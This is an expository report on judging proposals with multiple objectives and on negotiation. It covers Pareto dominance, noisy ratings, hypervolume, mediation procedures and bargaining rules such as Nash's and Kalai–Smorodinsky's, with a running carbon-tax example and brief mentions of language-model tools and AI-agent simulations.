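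That preference for empty space can remove a moderate proposal, as it does on the carbon-tax list. A, B, C and E form the first layer and D the second. If only three can survive, the algorithm drops D and then B. A, C and E each have the highest or lowest rating from some party, and the algorithm always treats such extremes as having unlimited space. B is the only one of the four in the middle for every party. Real populations are much larger, so a moderate proposal normally has a better chance, but someone looking for compromises should check which proposals the algorithm discarded.

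A language model can combine and alter proposals written as text. *Harmony Harness* (2026) applies evolutionary search to the software that surrounds an AI agent, using the Chebyshev method to judge each new version. The search rejects versions that improve on one objective by getting worse on the other. The paper also notes that the Chebyshev method's advantage over weighted sums matters only when the objectives conflict. On one security benchmark, the last generation contained a version that was best on both objectives, but a single proposal is less likely to be best for every political party.

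Language models can also run the search for people who don't know the methods, but this adds a new source of error. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) tested such an interface on courier scheduling at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. When a user repeatedly asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, the model used a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on delivery delay and later 0.9. It put delivery delay strictly first only after the user named the method for doing so. The resulting schedule had the same delivery delay as the previous one, 285 minutes, but more pickup delay, so the previous schedule dominated it.

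When the user asked for something "between" two earlier schedules, the model averaged their weights. If the earlier results were (10, 0) and (0, 10), no average of the weights would produce (4, 4), so a user could easily conclude that no even compromise exists. Ceyhan recommends showing users the weights so that they can correct them.

### A direct test when preferences depend on distance

An evaluator can sometimes test a proposal without a list of alternatives. In the spatial model of politics, a policy is a point in a space whose axes are the issues, and each party has an ideal point in that space. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls preferences Euclidean if everyone prefers policies closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance. The efficient policies are then exactly the convex hull of the ideal points, the region a rubber band would enclose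 if stretched around them. For two parties, the hull is the line segment between their ideal points.

Suppose a package has two parts, a carbon price and payments to rural households, each on a scale from 0 to 10. X wants neither, so its ideal is (0, 0). Y wants a high price and no payments, (10, 0), and Z wants the reverse, (0, 10). The hull is the triangle with those corners. The package (6, 6) is outside it. Moving to (5, 5), the nearest point of the triangle, cuts the distance to X's ideal from 8.5 to 7.1 and the distance to each of Y's and Z's ideals from 7.2 to 7.1, so all three parties gain.

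The same move works from any point outside a hull. Inside, it always fails. If $x_i$ are the ideal points, a policy $p$ in the hull is a weighted average of them:

$$p = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 .$$

Moving from $p$ by any $v$ changes the squared distance to party $i$'s ideal $x_i$ by $|v|^2 - 2\,v\cdot(x_i - p)$. If $p$ is a weighted average of the ideals with no negative weights, the weighted average of $v\cdot(x_i-p)$ is zero. That term must then be zero or negative for at least one party with a positive weight, and that party ends up further away. We can therefore test a package by solving for the weights and checking whether any are negative. The package (3, 3) is efficient because its weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while (6, 6) is not because it would need −0.2, 0.6 and 0.6.

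Drawing this conclusion from only three ideal points requires strong assumptions. Every policy in the space has to be available, and all parties have to give the issues the same relative importance. If Y cares mostly about the carbon price and Z mostly about the payments, the efficient policies between them follow a curve instead of a straight line. *Euclidean Revealed Preferences* tested the spatial model on individual votes in three US national elections and strongly rejected it in all three. Voters also judge candidates on things other than policy, such as competence, so that result is weaker evidence against the model when parties are comparing written packages. It is still a good reason to ask the parties whether they prefer (5, 5) instead of inferring it from their ideal points.

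### Many objectives and noisy ratings

Dominance becomes rare as the number of parties grows. Suppose $k$ parties rate two proposals independently and never give ties. The chance that all of them prefer the first is $1/2^k$, and the same goes for the second. The chance that neither dominates is therefore

$$1 - 2^{\,1-k} .$$

If parties rank proposals independently and at random, the chance that neither of two proposals is better for everyone is 50% with two parties, 75% with three and 99.8% with ten. A list of 100 such proposals contains about 5 efficient ones with two parties, 14 with three and 94 with ten, so calling a proposal efficient means very little when there are ten parties.

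Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, found the same pattern in randomly generated test problems. Fewer than 5% of solutions were efficient with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99% with 20. They also note that dominance is more common when objectives tend to rise together and rarer when they conflict. Political objectives often conflict. For example, X and Z rank the five carbon-tax proposals in almost opposite orders. They agree only that B is better than D, which is why this is the only case of dominance in the table.

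Even that one case is hard to detect if the ratings are noisy. Suppose the table shows the true ratings, and each measured rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two ratings then has an error with a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$. B's true leads over D are 5 points for X, 5 for Y and 2 for Z. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, the chance that B leads in all three measured columns is

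$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{5}{5.66}\right)^2 \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2}{5.66}\right) \approx 0.81^2 \times 0.64 \approx 0.42 .$$

In the measured ratings, B dominates D only about 42% of the time. D dominates B about 1% of the time, and in the remaining cases neither dominates.

Noise also causes the opposite mistake. B doesn't dominate C, because Z prefers C by 6 points, but B will appear to dominate C in the measured ratings about 14% of the time. An evaluator who trusts those ratings will then discard C, Z's favourite proposal.

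More ratings make it easier to detect that one proposal dominates another. With four independent ratings behind each number, B's dominance over D shows up about 70% of the time, and with 16 it shows up 92% of the time. It also helps to have the same people rate both proposals, because a rater's generosity then raises both scores and cancels out in the comparison.

### Reporting more than a yes or no

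Approximate dominance deals with noise by ignoring small losses. If the evaluator ignores losses of up to 5 points, B beats D in the measured ratings about 82% of the time instead of 42%, but B also beats C about 43% of the time instead of 14%. A tolerance wide enough to absorb the noise can also hide a real loss, in this case Z's. The tolerance should be smaller than any loss a party would care about, and if the noise is larger than that, the evaluator needs better ratings.

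It is safer to attach a confidence level to the claim that B is better than D for everyone. For 95% confidence, it is enough to run a one-sided test at that level for each party and require every test to pass. B would need a measured lead of about 9.3 points for every party with a single rating per party, or about 2.3 points with 16 ratings per party. If only some of the tests pass, the evaluator can report "better for X and Y, too close to call for Z", which is more useful to a mediator than "incomparable".

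Dominance is more common and easier to detect when there are fewer objectives. Y's ratings are redundant for the efficiency test, since X and Z alone put the same four proposals on the frontier. Leaving Y out raises the chance of detecting B's dominance over D from 42% to 52%. Leaving Z out would wrongly reduce the frontier to E, which would then dominate every other proposal. Before dropping a party's ratings, the evaluator should check that the frontier stays the same without them. The evaluator should still include every party when comparing proposals with the fallback, because each has its own reason to refuse.

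A distance to the frontier shows how much is at stake. One simple version takes the largest number of points by which some alternative beats $p$ for every party at once:

$$\max_{q} \, \min_i \, \bigl(r_i(q) - r_i(p)\bigr) .$$

*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* describes the same idea as the amount a proposal would have to gain on every objective to stop being dominated. For D, this distance is 2 points, because B scores at least 2 points higher for everyone. That may not be enough to justify reopening a negotiation. If the version of E with payments to Z is available, D's distance rises to 8 points, which probably is enough.

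Optimisers often judge a whole set of proposals by its hypervolume. Each proposal that improves on a reference point defines a box between that point and its own ratings, and the hypervolume is the total volume of these boxes, counting overlaps once. With the fallback as the reference point, A, B and C together cover 17,250 cubic points. D adds nothing because its box lies inside B's, and E adds nothing because Z rates it below the fallback. The version of E with payments roughly doubles the total to 34,506, which is a larger increase than any of the original proposals adds.

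If a new draft raises the hypervolume, it offers a combination of ratings that no earlier draft matched, so the measure can help check whether further drafting is worthwhile. Some algorithms, such as SMS-EMOA, use hypervolume directly in their search. SMS-EMOA discards dominated proposals first, then whichever proposal adds the least hypervolume. On the carbon-tax list, with the fallback as the reference point, it would drop D and E and keep B, which NSGA-II would have discarded.

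The volumes depend on the rating scales. Stretching Z's scale evenly away from the fallback multiplies every volume by the same factor, so comparisons between sets stay the same. Stretching it unevenly, for example by making the step from 40 to 50 count for more than the step from 30 to 40, can change which set has the larger volume. Neither change affects the result of the dominance test.

### Showing a large frontier in a few proposals

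A search can easily leave hundreds of efficient proposals, far more than negotiators will read. Several recent papers give methods for choosing a few to represent the rest. *Minimum Riesz s-Energy Subset Selection in Ordered Point Sets via Dynamic Programming* (2025) chooses 15 well-spread points from a two-objective frontier of 1,000 by treating the selected points like electric charges that repel each other. *Approximate Pareto Frontiers for Submodular Utility and Cost Tradeoffs* (2026) uses one point to represent a range of budgets, within a tolerance that the user sets. It uses more points where the frontier is steep and fewer where extra spending adds little benefit.

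Both examples have two objectives, which makes the task much easier. A two-party frontier runs in a line from one party's favourite to the other's. With three parties there is no such line, and Boehmer and Wittmann prove that finding the best short list is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They compare three ways to define "best":

- *Uniformity* makes the two most similar proposals on the short list as different as possible.
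- *Coverage* makes sure that every proposal left out is close to one on the list.
- *Directed coverage*, their own measure, counts only the points by which a proposal left out beats the one standing in for it.

Choosing a short list by uniformity or coverage can exclude a proposal because it has improved, which is hard to defend to whoever improved it. Choosing by directed coverage never does this, although it sometimes results in two nearly identical proposals, which uniformity avoids. On 19 test problems, the short lists chosen for uniformity or coverage were typically more than 50% worse on directed coverage than the best possible list. Differences in hypervolume were much smaller.

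In a negotiation, it makes sense to remove the proposals that any party would refuse before making the short list. Suppose a mediator removes E and wants to show two of A, B and C. Uniformity selects A and C, which are furthest apart. Directed coverage selects A and B, because C beats B by only 6 points in total, so B counts as a close substitute for C. But all 6 points are in Z's column, and C is Z's favourite. Directed coverage adds points across columns, which is reasonable for one minister with three aims but much less so for three parties. A mediator who uses it could add each party's favourite acceptable proposal to the list by hand.

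## Improving a proposal by trading across issues

When one proposal dominates another, the extra value often comes from combining issues that the parties had been settling one at a time. Suppose two parties have to settle two issues. Party 1 gives the first issue 80% of its weight and the second 20%, and party 2 does the reverse. If party 1 gets a share $a$ of what is at stake in the first issue and a share $b$ in the second, the ratings are

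$$r_1 = 80a + 20b, \qquad r_2 = 20(1-a) + 80(1-b) .$$

Splitting each issue evenly gives both parties a score of 50. If party 1 gets its way on the first issue and party 2 gets its way on the second, both score 80.

Parties that bargain over one issue at a time can't find this trade. With $b$ fixed, any increase in $a$ helps party 1 and hurts party 2, so every split of the first issue looks efficient. The same is true of the second issue. If they negotiate both issues together, party 2 can give up one percentage point of the first in return for one percentage point of the second. Each party then loses 0.2 rating points on one issue and gains 0.8 on the other.

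The gain depends on how differently the parties weight the issues. If both had weights of 80 and 20, their ratings would always add up to 100 and no trade could help both. With weights of 55/45 and 45/55, a full swap gives each party 55 instead of 50, which may not be worth the trouble. *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations* (Vo and Padgham, 2007) lists two other sources of joint gain: issues on which the parties don't directly conflict, and options within an issue that help one party more than they hurt the other.

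The move from D to B in the carbon-tax example could be a trade of this kind. Suppose B differs from D in two ways, with these effects on the ratings:

| Change to D | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher carbon price | −3 | +9 | −4 |
| Fuel rebates for firms and rural households | +8 | −4 | +6 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +2 |

X and Z would block the higher price on its own, and Y would block the rebates. All three gain from the two together.

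### How mediators find trades

A party that admits it hardly cares about an issue may concede that issue for nothing in return. Bragge (2019) describes the resulting dilemma in *Negotiation Analytics*, a set of university lecture slides. Each side thinks it should take advantage of an open opponent and protect itself against a tough one, so it doesn't reveal its priorities in either case. A mediator can avoid this problem by asking each party about its trade-offs in private.

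The answers are easiest to use as an additive score, an approach that the Harvard decision theorist Howard Raiffa helped to popularise. Each party divides 100 points of weight among the issues and scores every option within an issue from 0 to 1. If $p_k$ is what package $p$ does on issue $k$, party $i$'s rating of the package is

$$r_i(p) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, v_{ik}(p_k) ,$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight and $v_{ik}$ the score. Once the mediator has these numbers, a computer can rate every package and search for the efficient ones. The method asks a lot of the parties, since few politicians know how many points an issue is worth to them. It also breaks down when issues interact. If Z wants fuel rebates only when the carbon price is high, no single score for rebates is right, and the mediator has to treat the price and the rebates as one issue.

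In *Post-settlement settlements*, Raiffa (1985) proposed looking for improvements after the parties have agreed. Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that they pause before carrying out the deal and ask whether some change would make it better for both of them. The signed deal becomes their fallback, so nobody risks losing it by being more open. But the first deal also limits the second. If X, Y and Z have signed D, they can move only to B, and if they have signed A, which is efficient, they can't move at all.

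Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, developed the *single negotiating text*, a procedure that needs no numbers from the parties. In ordinary bargaining, each side proposes its own package and then retreats from it. In Fisher's procedure, a mediator writes one draft, tells the parties that it isn't final, and asks them only to criticise it. The mediator then writes a new draft intended to be better for everyone and repeats the process. The process stalls when fixing one party's complaint always creates a complaint from another. The draft may then be efficient, or the mediator may have missed a trade, and the mediator can't tell which from the complaints alone.

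The first draft also matters, even though it is provisional. *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position in a Single Negotiation Text* (Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues, 1995) tested this with 20 pairs of business students in Helsinki. One student in each pair represented labour and the other management, and they negotiated over wages, holidays, job security and fringe benefits. Each student had a private table showing how many points each option was worth to their side. The pairs received four drafts, each better for both sides than the one before, and the fourth was Pareto efficient.

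In eight Helsinki pairs, the first draft favoured one side and later drafts did not correct this. Seven of the eight final deals favoured that side too. A second experiment in New Mexico, where students used their own values instead of assigned points, gave the same result in 14 of 15 pairs. When later drafts in Helsinki corrected the bias, the researchers found no trace of it in the outcome. A mediator who discovers that a first draft was lopsided can therefore still correct the bias in later drafts. The parties' impressions are a poor guide to whether a draft is biased, since 10 of the 12 New Mexico students who received neutral drafts thought the drafts were biased.

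The Helsinki pairs could accept the fourth draft or keep negotiating. Thirteen pairs agreed on a different package, and nine of those packages were dominated by another possible package. One pair ended with 96 points for labour and 100 for management, although a package worth 103 to each was possible. The participants were students playing for course credit, but the result is a good reason to run the dominance test again on the final agreement.

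### Moving the draft step by step

Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations*, give the mediator a more systematic way to revise a draft. The parties answer simple questions about which of two packages they prefer, and never have to reveal their full ratings. Aalto University's *Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification* and *Mediation Process Reaching Joint Gain* describe the steps in software called Joint Gains:

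1. Starting from the current draft, each party makes a series of choices between two alternatives, which shows the direction in which it would most like the draft to move.
2. The software calculates a direction that improves the draft for everyone.
3. Each party makes more choices between pairs, to show how far it would like to go in that direction.
4. The software proposes a new draft. If every party prefers it to the current one, it becomes the current draft and the process starts again.

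In mathematical terms, let $\nabla r_i$ be the direction in which party $i$'s rating rises fastest. A small move $v$ helps every party if

$$v \cdot \nabla r_i > 0 \quad \text{for every } i .$$

In the earlier spatial example, the draft package is (6, 6) and the parties' ideals are (0, 0) for X, (10, 0) for Y and (0, 10) for Z. Lowering the carbon price and the rural payments by the same amount brings the draft closer to all three ideals. Along that line, X prefers (0, 0), while Y and Z both prefer (5, 5). The mediator proposes (5, 5), the nearer of these points to the draft, and everyone accepts because it takes nobody past their favourite point on the line. From there, Y wants a higher price and lower payments, and Z wants the opposite. No change helps both, so the process stops at an efficient package.

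A different starting point can give a different result. From (8, 4), the same diagonal move ends at (7, 3), which is also efficient but suits Y much better. Aalto University's *Sessions* explains that Joint Gains lets a mediator run several sessions from different starting drafts. Each session produces its own efficient package, and the parties then have to choose among them, which is a separate problem.

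The method is designed for issues that can change by small amounts, such as a tax rate. It is much less useful for deciding which party gets the finance ministry. It can also stop too early if a party dislikes every small change but would welcome a large one. For example, a rural party might see no use in higher payments until they are large enough to keep a bus service running. The mediator then also needs to try packages far from the current draft.

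### A climate simulation and a real tax dispute

In March 2026, the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo published *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations* (Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont, 2026), which applied several of these ideas in a simulation of global climate talks. Thiessen and Bunzl had a stake in the result. Thiessen invented Smartsettle, the negotiation system used in the simulation, and Bunzl co-founded Simpol, which campaigns for countries to adopt policies simultaneously, as the simulated agreement assumes they will.

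The simulation reduced the world to six blocs: the Global North, China and Russia, emerging high emitters, the Global South, small island states and the least developed countries. AI agents played the blocs. The researchers supervised the agents' preferences, which they had based on public statements, emissions data and economic profiles. The package covered each bloc's emissions cuts, the penalties for missing them, technology sharing, verification and a global climate fund partly funded by a small tax on currency trades.

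Each bloc entered its preferences privately. Three rounds of blind bidding produced a provisional deal, called the baseline in the paper. The software then looked for the package that maximised the smallest gain any bloc made over this baseline. All six blocs gained, and the paper reports an overall improvement of about 30%, with total benefits approaching $1 trillion a year. The final package cut annual emissions by 6.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, about 12% of the world total.

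It is unsurprising that no bloc lost, because the procedure maximised the smallest gain and could always keep the baseline, which gave every bloc a gain of zero. The 30% figure also depends on the researchers' deliberate choice to stop the bidding after three rounds, which left more room for improvement in the second stage. And because the baseline was already a deal, the figure doesn't measure how much better the package is than having no agreement.

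Without the climate fund, no package put the Global South above its baseline while remaining acceptable to the other blocs. This result is more informative, and it resembles the 80/20 case on a larger scale, with money compensating for emissions cuts. But it too follows from the preferences that the researchers assigned. If those preferences are right, a simulation like this can show that an agreement exists and that the software can find it. It doesn't test whether governments have those preferences, would enter them honestly or would keep their promises.

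Thiessen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents did not reproduce real diplomatic behaviour, and recommend shadow negotiations and pilot projects next. They also conclude that the main obstacle to climate agreements is the structure of the talks. Testing that would require the same agents to negotiate over emissions alone. Thiessen and colleagues argue that the agents would do worse in that case, but do not report such a run.

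Evidence from real political actors is rarer. The best-documented case in this report is a dispute over energy taxes in Finland, which Bragge mediated in 1995 and 1996. The participants were a Green member of parliament, a researcher from the Green League and officials from two industry federations. Industry feared for its competitiveness, while the Greens wanted higher energy taxes and lower taxes on labour.

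Bragge interviewed the four separately and identified six issues, which could be combined into 648 packages. Participants judged 27 of these, and Bragge used regression to estimate how much weight each person gave to each issue. These estimates helped produce a first negotiating text. The group met in January 1996 and agreed on the fifth version by April. Under the agreement, revenue from the disputed taxes would rise from 2.8 billion to 8 billion Finnish marks by 2000, and the extra money would pay for cuts in labour taxes. In exchange, energy-intensive firms facing international competition would get refunds. Bragge estimated that the agreed text was close in value to one of the efficient packages.

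That August, the government decided to raise energy taxes by 1.1 billion marks and cut taxes on earned income by the same amount, without increasing industry's total tax burden. Parliament approved the new model in December. Bragge says the decision broadly resembled the group's text and that the contacts made in the talks were crucial. But Bragge was the mediator, and the Greens were pushing for the same changes in the budget negotiations, so it is hard to judge how much the mediation contributed. Still, the case shows that people on opposite sides of a real dispute will answer these questions and negotiate from the results.

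The agreed text also said no separate measures would compensate for adverse effects on income distribution. A low-income household with a higher heating bill could have lost from a deal that both the Greens and industry liked.

### When trades hurt people outside them

Riker and Brams (1973) made the most influential objection to this kind of dealing in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. They showed that a series of trades can leave everyone worse off, even though each trade benefits the people who make it. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review of the theory, sets out Riker and Brams's example, in which three legislators vote by majority on six bills. The table shows how much each legislator gains or loses if a bill passes. A bill that fails is worth zero.

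| Legislator | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 | Bill 5 | Bill 6 | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleo | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trading, every bill passes by two votes to one. But Ben cares more about stopping bill 2 than about passing bill 1, and Cleo cares more about stopping bill 1 than about passing bill 2. Ben agrees to vote against bill 1 if Cleo votes against bill 2, and both bills fail. Ana and Ben then do the same with bills 3 and 4, and Ana and Cleo with bills 5 and 6.

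| Stage | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bills 1 and 2 fail | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bills 3 and 4 also fail | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Bills 5 and 6 also fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each trade, the two traders gain 2 points each and the third legislator loses 6. Each legislator makes two trades and is left out of one, for a net loss of 2. A legislator who refuses to trade can still lose points, because the other two can trade with each other. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial but that systematic trading can produce the paradox. In an extension, *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that the paradox can also arise when decisions have to be unanimous.

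The solution is to score the whole package for everyone it affects, including people outside the trade. Each of the three trades fails this test because the legislator left out loses 6 points. The final result also fails, because passing all six bills dominates passing none. As Casella and Macé point out, the three legislators together would want to trade back to where they started.

Letting larger groups trade doesn't remove the need for this check. Casella and Macé report a proof that, if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always ends in a stable and efficient outcome. But if Ben and Cleo follow their first trade with another, on bills 3 and 6, only bills 4 and 5 pass, which gives Ben and Cleo 5 points each and Ana −8. This outcome is stable because no further trade would benefit everyone involved. It is also efficient, but Ana was much better off before the trading began.

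Putting issues into a single bill has the same weakness. Suppose three voters each have a favourite project that is worth 5 to them and −2 to each of the others. Every project would lose a separate vote by two to one, but a bill containing all three gives everyone $5 - 2 - 2 = 1$. If the favourite project is worth only 3, the same bill leaves everyone at −1. Casella and Macé describe how an agenda setter could still get all three projects through by cutting each in half and writing three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Two voters gain half a point from each bill and pass it over the third voter's opposition, but together the bills leave all three voters worse off. Someone who checked only for majority support would count each bill as a successful compromise.

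In the carbon-tax example, E could be a trade between X and Y at Z's expense. A mediator who interviewed only X and Y would record it as a large joint gain. Interviewing Z as well would reveal the loss and give the mediator a reason to look for a wider trade, such as the payments to Z discussed earlier. An evaluator has to estimate the ratings of people who can't attend the talks, such as low-income households in the Finnish case, or ask a sample of them. Those ratings will be less certain than the negotiators' own.

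## Choosing among efficient proposals

Removing every proposal that another dominates or that some party would refuse leaves A, B and C, each a different party's favourite. Choosing among them means deciding how much one party's gain should count against another's. *Scalarisation* does this with a formula that combines each proposal's ratings into a single number, and the evaluator picks the proposal with the highest number. The table shows four such numbers for the proposals that improve on the fallback.

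| Proposal | Sum of gains | Smallest gain | Product of gains | Smallest share of best attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **83** | 5 | 5,400 | 0.28 |
| B | 77 | 12 | **12,600** | **0.58** |
| C | 58 | **18** | 7,200 | 0.33 |
| D | 65 | 10 | 7,500 | 0.50 |

D shows that a dominated proposal can outscore an efficient one. B dominates D, but D has a higher product than C, which is efficient, and also beats C on the sum and in the last column. As with weighted sums, the proposal with the highest product can't be dominated if all its gains are positive. Lower-ranked proposals can be, so proposals need to be tested for dominance before they are shortlisted by score.

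The fallback test also has to come first, because the sum rule would otherwise pick E. Without the test, the product rule can also give a high score to a proposal that leaves two parties worse off, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Two losses of 20 and a gain of 40 give a product of 16,000, which is more than B's score.

### Adding the gains or protecting the worst-off

The sum rule is the simplest:

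$$\max_p \sum_i g_i(p) .$$

The sum of the parties' gains expresses the utilitarian idea that a point of gain counts the same whoever gets it. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that adding up the ratings is the only ranking method that treats all parties alike, ranks a proposal above any that it dominates, compares two proposals using only their own ratings, and does not depend on where each party puts the zero on its scale. Adding up gains produces the same ranking, because subtracting each party's fallback rating lowers every proposal's total by the same amount.

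The maximin rule looks only at the party that gains least:

$$\max_p \min_i g_i(p) .$$

The rule's appeal is that it makes the strongest complaint as small as possible. Ehud Kalai found the conditions that single out this rule in 1977, and Kıbrıs (2008) explains them in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The most distinctive condition is that nobody loses when more agreements become possible. This holds when the parties can adjust an agreement by small amounts, but it fails when they choose from a short list of proposals. If C is drafted last, the rule first picks B and then switches to C, so X loses 15 points and Y loses 10.

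Maximin scores also don't reflect improvements for anyone except the worst-off. If a redraft of C raises Y's gain from 20 to 25 and changes nothing else, both versions score 18. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second-smallest gains, then the third-smallest, and so on. It therefore picks the redraft, and it never picks a dominated proposal.

An evaluator has to decide whether "worst-off" refers to gains or to ratings. Both measures favour the same proposal in the table only because every party's fallback is 30. If the coming expiry of a rural subsidy lowered Z's fallback to 15, Z's gain would rise by 15 points under every proposal. The smallest gain would then be largest under B, at 27, while the lowest rating would still be highest under C, at 48. An evaluator who measures gains treats Z's poor prospects without a deal as a reason to give it less, which suits a theory of bargaining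 better than a theory of justice. John Rawls, after whom the rule is often named, was concerned with how well off people end up, and he applied the idea to a society's basic institutions.

### Multiplying the gains

The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash:

$$\max_p \prod_i g_i(p), \qquad g_i(p) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i .$$

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect from a negotiation. In the form that Kıbrıs gives them, the conditions on the answer are:

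1. *Efficiency.* No available agreement dominates the chosen one.
2. *Symmetry.* If the possible gains look the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
3. *Scale invariance.* Multiplying one party's ratings by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the chosen agreement.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some options disappear but the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice.

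Only the product rule meets all four conditions, provided the parties can also agree on lotteries between agreements. We can rescale both parties' numbers so that the agreement with the highest product gives each a gain of 1. No possible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between (1, 1) and a small chance of that agreement would have a product above 1, the highest possible. All possible agreements therefore lie in the symmetric region where gains add up to at most 2. If everything in that region were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable agreements leaves (1, 1) in place, so by the fourth condition it is still the choice.

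In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap goods such as a book, a bat and a pen without using money. The product rule selects a trade worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. If they could swap only whole goods, maximin would select one worth 8 to Bill and 6 to Jack. The sum rule ranks several trades equally because they all reach the highest possible total, 18. One is worth 14 to Bill and 4 to Jack, and another is worth 18 to Bill and nothing to Jack.

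Multiplying the gains makes the score depend on the percentage change in each gain. Moving from B to A raises X's gain by 71% but cuts Y's by 40% and Z's by 58%, for a total of −27%. Moving from B to C raises Z's gain by 50% but cuts X's by 43% and Y's by 33%, for a total of −26%. Engineers call an outcome *proportionally fair* if no available move away from it has percentage changes that add up to more than zero. Such an outcome always has the highest product.

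The rule is sensitive to small gains for the same reason. If Z's gain from A were 12 instead of 5, A's product would be 12,960 and A would win. Rating errors of a few points are common, so an evaluator should check how much the smallest gains would have to change to produce a different winner.

Nash intended the rule partly as a prediction, and later work supports using it as one. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of two people who take turns making offers, Kıbrıs explains, the result approaches the Nash agreement as both become more patient. But a good prediction of what bargainers will do isn't necessarily a good recommendation. Kıbrıs describes the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants to be high. If neither side minds risk, the product rule sets the tariff at one half. If the candidate dislikes risk (its rating is the square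 root of the tariff), the tariff falls to one third. An arbitrator might find it hard to explain to the candidate that it gets less because it is more afraid of the talks collapsing.

The proof also doesn't carry over unchanged to a short list of drafts. In *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, a survey of cases without lotteries, Xu and Yoshihara (2020) point out that several options can tie for the highest product. Suppose two parties can choose gains of (6, 2), (2, 6) or (3, 3). The first two tie at 12 and the equal split scores 9, so the rule treats the parties alike only in that it leaves open which of them to favour. If the parties would accept a coin toss between the first two options, it would give each an expected gain of 4 and score 16.

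Bargaining theorists also use a weighted version, $\prod_i g_i(p)^{w_i}$, for parties of unequal strength. With equal weights, a party can change the result by splitting. If Z became three organisations with identical gains, each counted as a party, the product rule would switch from B to C. Maximin would still pick C, however many organisations Z became. Maximin is therefore harder to game, but it also counts a party of ten people as much as a party of ten million.

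One formula contains all three rules. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, describe the α-fair family, which in its usual form maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i(p)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} ,$$

with $\log g_i(p)$ as each term when α is 1. Setting α to 0 gives the sum rule and setting it to 1 gives the product rule, while very high values approach maximin. On the carbon-tax list, A wins when α is below about 0.25, B wins from there to about 2.6, and C wins above that. An evaluator who can't defend an exact α can still say that B wins over a wide middle range.

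### Kalai–Smorodinsky and the dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed comparing each party's gain with the most it could hope for. Let $g_i^*$ be party $i$'s highest gain from any proposal that no party would refuse. The rule is then

$$\max_p \min_i \frac{g_i(p)}{g_i^*} .$$

In the carbon-tax example, the highest possible gains are 60 for X, 30 for Y and 18 for Z. B gives them 58%, 100% and 67% of those amounts, so its smallest share is 58%. C gives X only a third of its highest possible gain, and A gives Z just over a quarter.

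In the original version for two parties, both get the same share. A list of drafts rarely contains such a proposal, and Xu and Yoshihara note that the standard definition may then not apply. The natural fix is to choose the proposal whose smallest share is largest. With three or more parties, equal shares can also be inefficient. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) solved this by applying leximin to the shares.

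Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three conditions and replaced the fourth with *individual monotonicity*. Suppose two parties can have gains of (75, 75), (100, 0) or (0, 100), or a lottery between them. Nash's product rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select (75, 75). Now suppose (100, 70) also becomes possible. Whatever party 1 gets, party 2 can now have at least as much as before, and the most each party could hope for is still 100. The product rule switches to (100, 70), so party 2 loses 5 points because the opportunities improved. Individual monotonicity rules out losses like this, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both parties rise to about 77.

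A drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that options nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose Z's allies add proposal F to the carbon-tax list, with a gain of 60 for Z and nothing for X or Y. Z's highest attainable gain rises from 18 to 60. B's smallest share falls to 0.20 and C's to 0.30, so the rule switches to C, Z's favourite among the original proposals. The product rule stays with B. Nash defended independence by arguing that two people who would agree on an option should also be willing to agree not to consider others.

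No rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with the other three conditions. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that, given those three, independence leads only to Nash's rule and monotonicity only to Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Which condition matters more seems to depend on where the list of proposals came from. If a budget or a technology determines what is possible, a party's best attainable gain is real information about its position. If the parties can add drafts themselves, and a language model can write a hundred extreme ones in an hour, independence matters more.

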